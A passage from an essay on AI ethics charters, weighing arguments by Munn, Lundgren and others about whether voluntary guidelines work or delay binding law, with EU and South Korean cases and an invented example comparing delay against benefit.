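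Lundgren replies that Munn picks weak guidelines and ignores better ones. A guideline can require developers to choose a measure of fairness, test against it and publish the choice, without settling what fairness means. He draws on a set of guidelines with more than 70 requirements, one of which requires developers to balance a system's performance against how easily people can understand it, and notes that both matter in recruitment. Under guidelines like these, the recruitment programmer could still choose a measure that made the model look fair, but a client could see the choice and object to it.

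Lundgren accepts that guidelines lack enforcement on their own, but thinks that laws or standards can provide it. His argument defends the indirect routes but largely concedes Munn's point about the direct one. His examples show what a good guideline can contain, but not what developers do with it. He mentions the ban on smoking in aeroplanes as a global standard that worked, but laws and cabin crews enforced that ban.

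### Do charters delay binding law?

All three critics object, more seriously, that charters can postpone laws that would work better. A company that has signed up to principles can tell legislators that it is already regulating itself. McMillan and Brown add in *Against ethical AI guidelines and self interest* that writing guidelines can dilute people's existing rights.

Some evidence of industry's motives comes from the EU's expert group. In a blog post, Haggstrom (2019) quotes one of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who accused industry of cultivating ethical debates "to buy time". Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that industry representatives succeeded in removing the guidelines' unalterable principles. Metzinger had lost that argument, so he wasn't neutral, but he had taken part in the negotiations.

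Industry's success carried over only partly into the law. Metzinger had wanted red lines on autonomous weapons and on governments scoring their citizens. The AI Act bans some forms of social scoring but exempts military AI. The guidelines also did little to delay legislation once they were published, since von der Leyen promised a law about three months later. Any delay probably came in 2018, when the Commission chose to request guidelines instead of drafting a law.

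South Korea is a mixed case. Its 2018 principles were incorporated into a statute, but the government used its 2020 standards to endorse self-regulation. Park and colleagues describe this as a "promote-first, regulate-later" approach. They also argue that international recommendations on AI put little pressure on Korea to change course because compliance was voluntary, and that the international discussions gave Korea a chance to question strict obligations on industry. This supports the critics, because non-binding principles made it easier for a government to hold back from regulating.

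But demands for a law continued after the 2020 standards. In May 2021, five months after their publication, 120 Korean civic groups called for AI legislation, and members of parliament proposed bills that year. The Lee Luda scandal probably did more than the standards to prompt these efforts.

Comparing countries doesn't settle whether charters delay laws. The EU passed a broad AI law about five years after its first charter, and South Korea and Japan did so after about six. Australia published its principles in 2019 and decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws. To tell whether the charters caused any delay, we would need to know when each government would have legislated without one. Few governments without a charter are available for comparison, because 42 countries adopted the OECD principles in 2019 alone.

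If a charter delays a law even briefly, the delay could do more harm than the charter directly does good. As an invented example, suppose a law would prevent ten biased releases a year and, without a charter, would take effect in five years. A charter prevents one biased release a year until the law arrives. Over 15 years, the charter does more good than harm only if it delays the law by less than about seven months. But if the charter also improves the law, so that it prevents 12 biased releases a year, the charter could delay it by more than two years and still do more good than harm. A charter's effect on the content of a later law can therefore matter more than its effect on the developers who read it. The EU's guidelines, for example, gave legislators a list of requirements to work from. The risk of a harmful delay is greater when a government uses a charter to promise self-regulation,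 as South Korea did in 2020.
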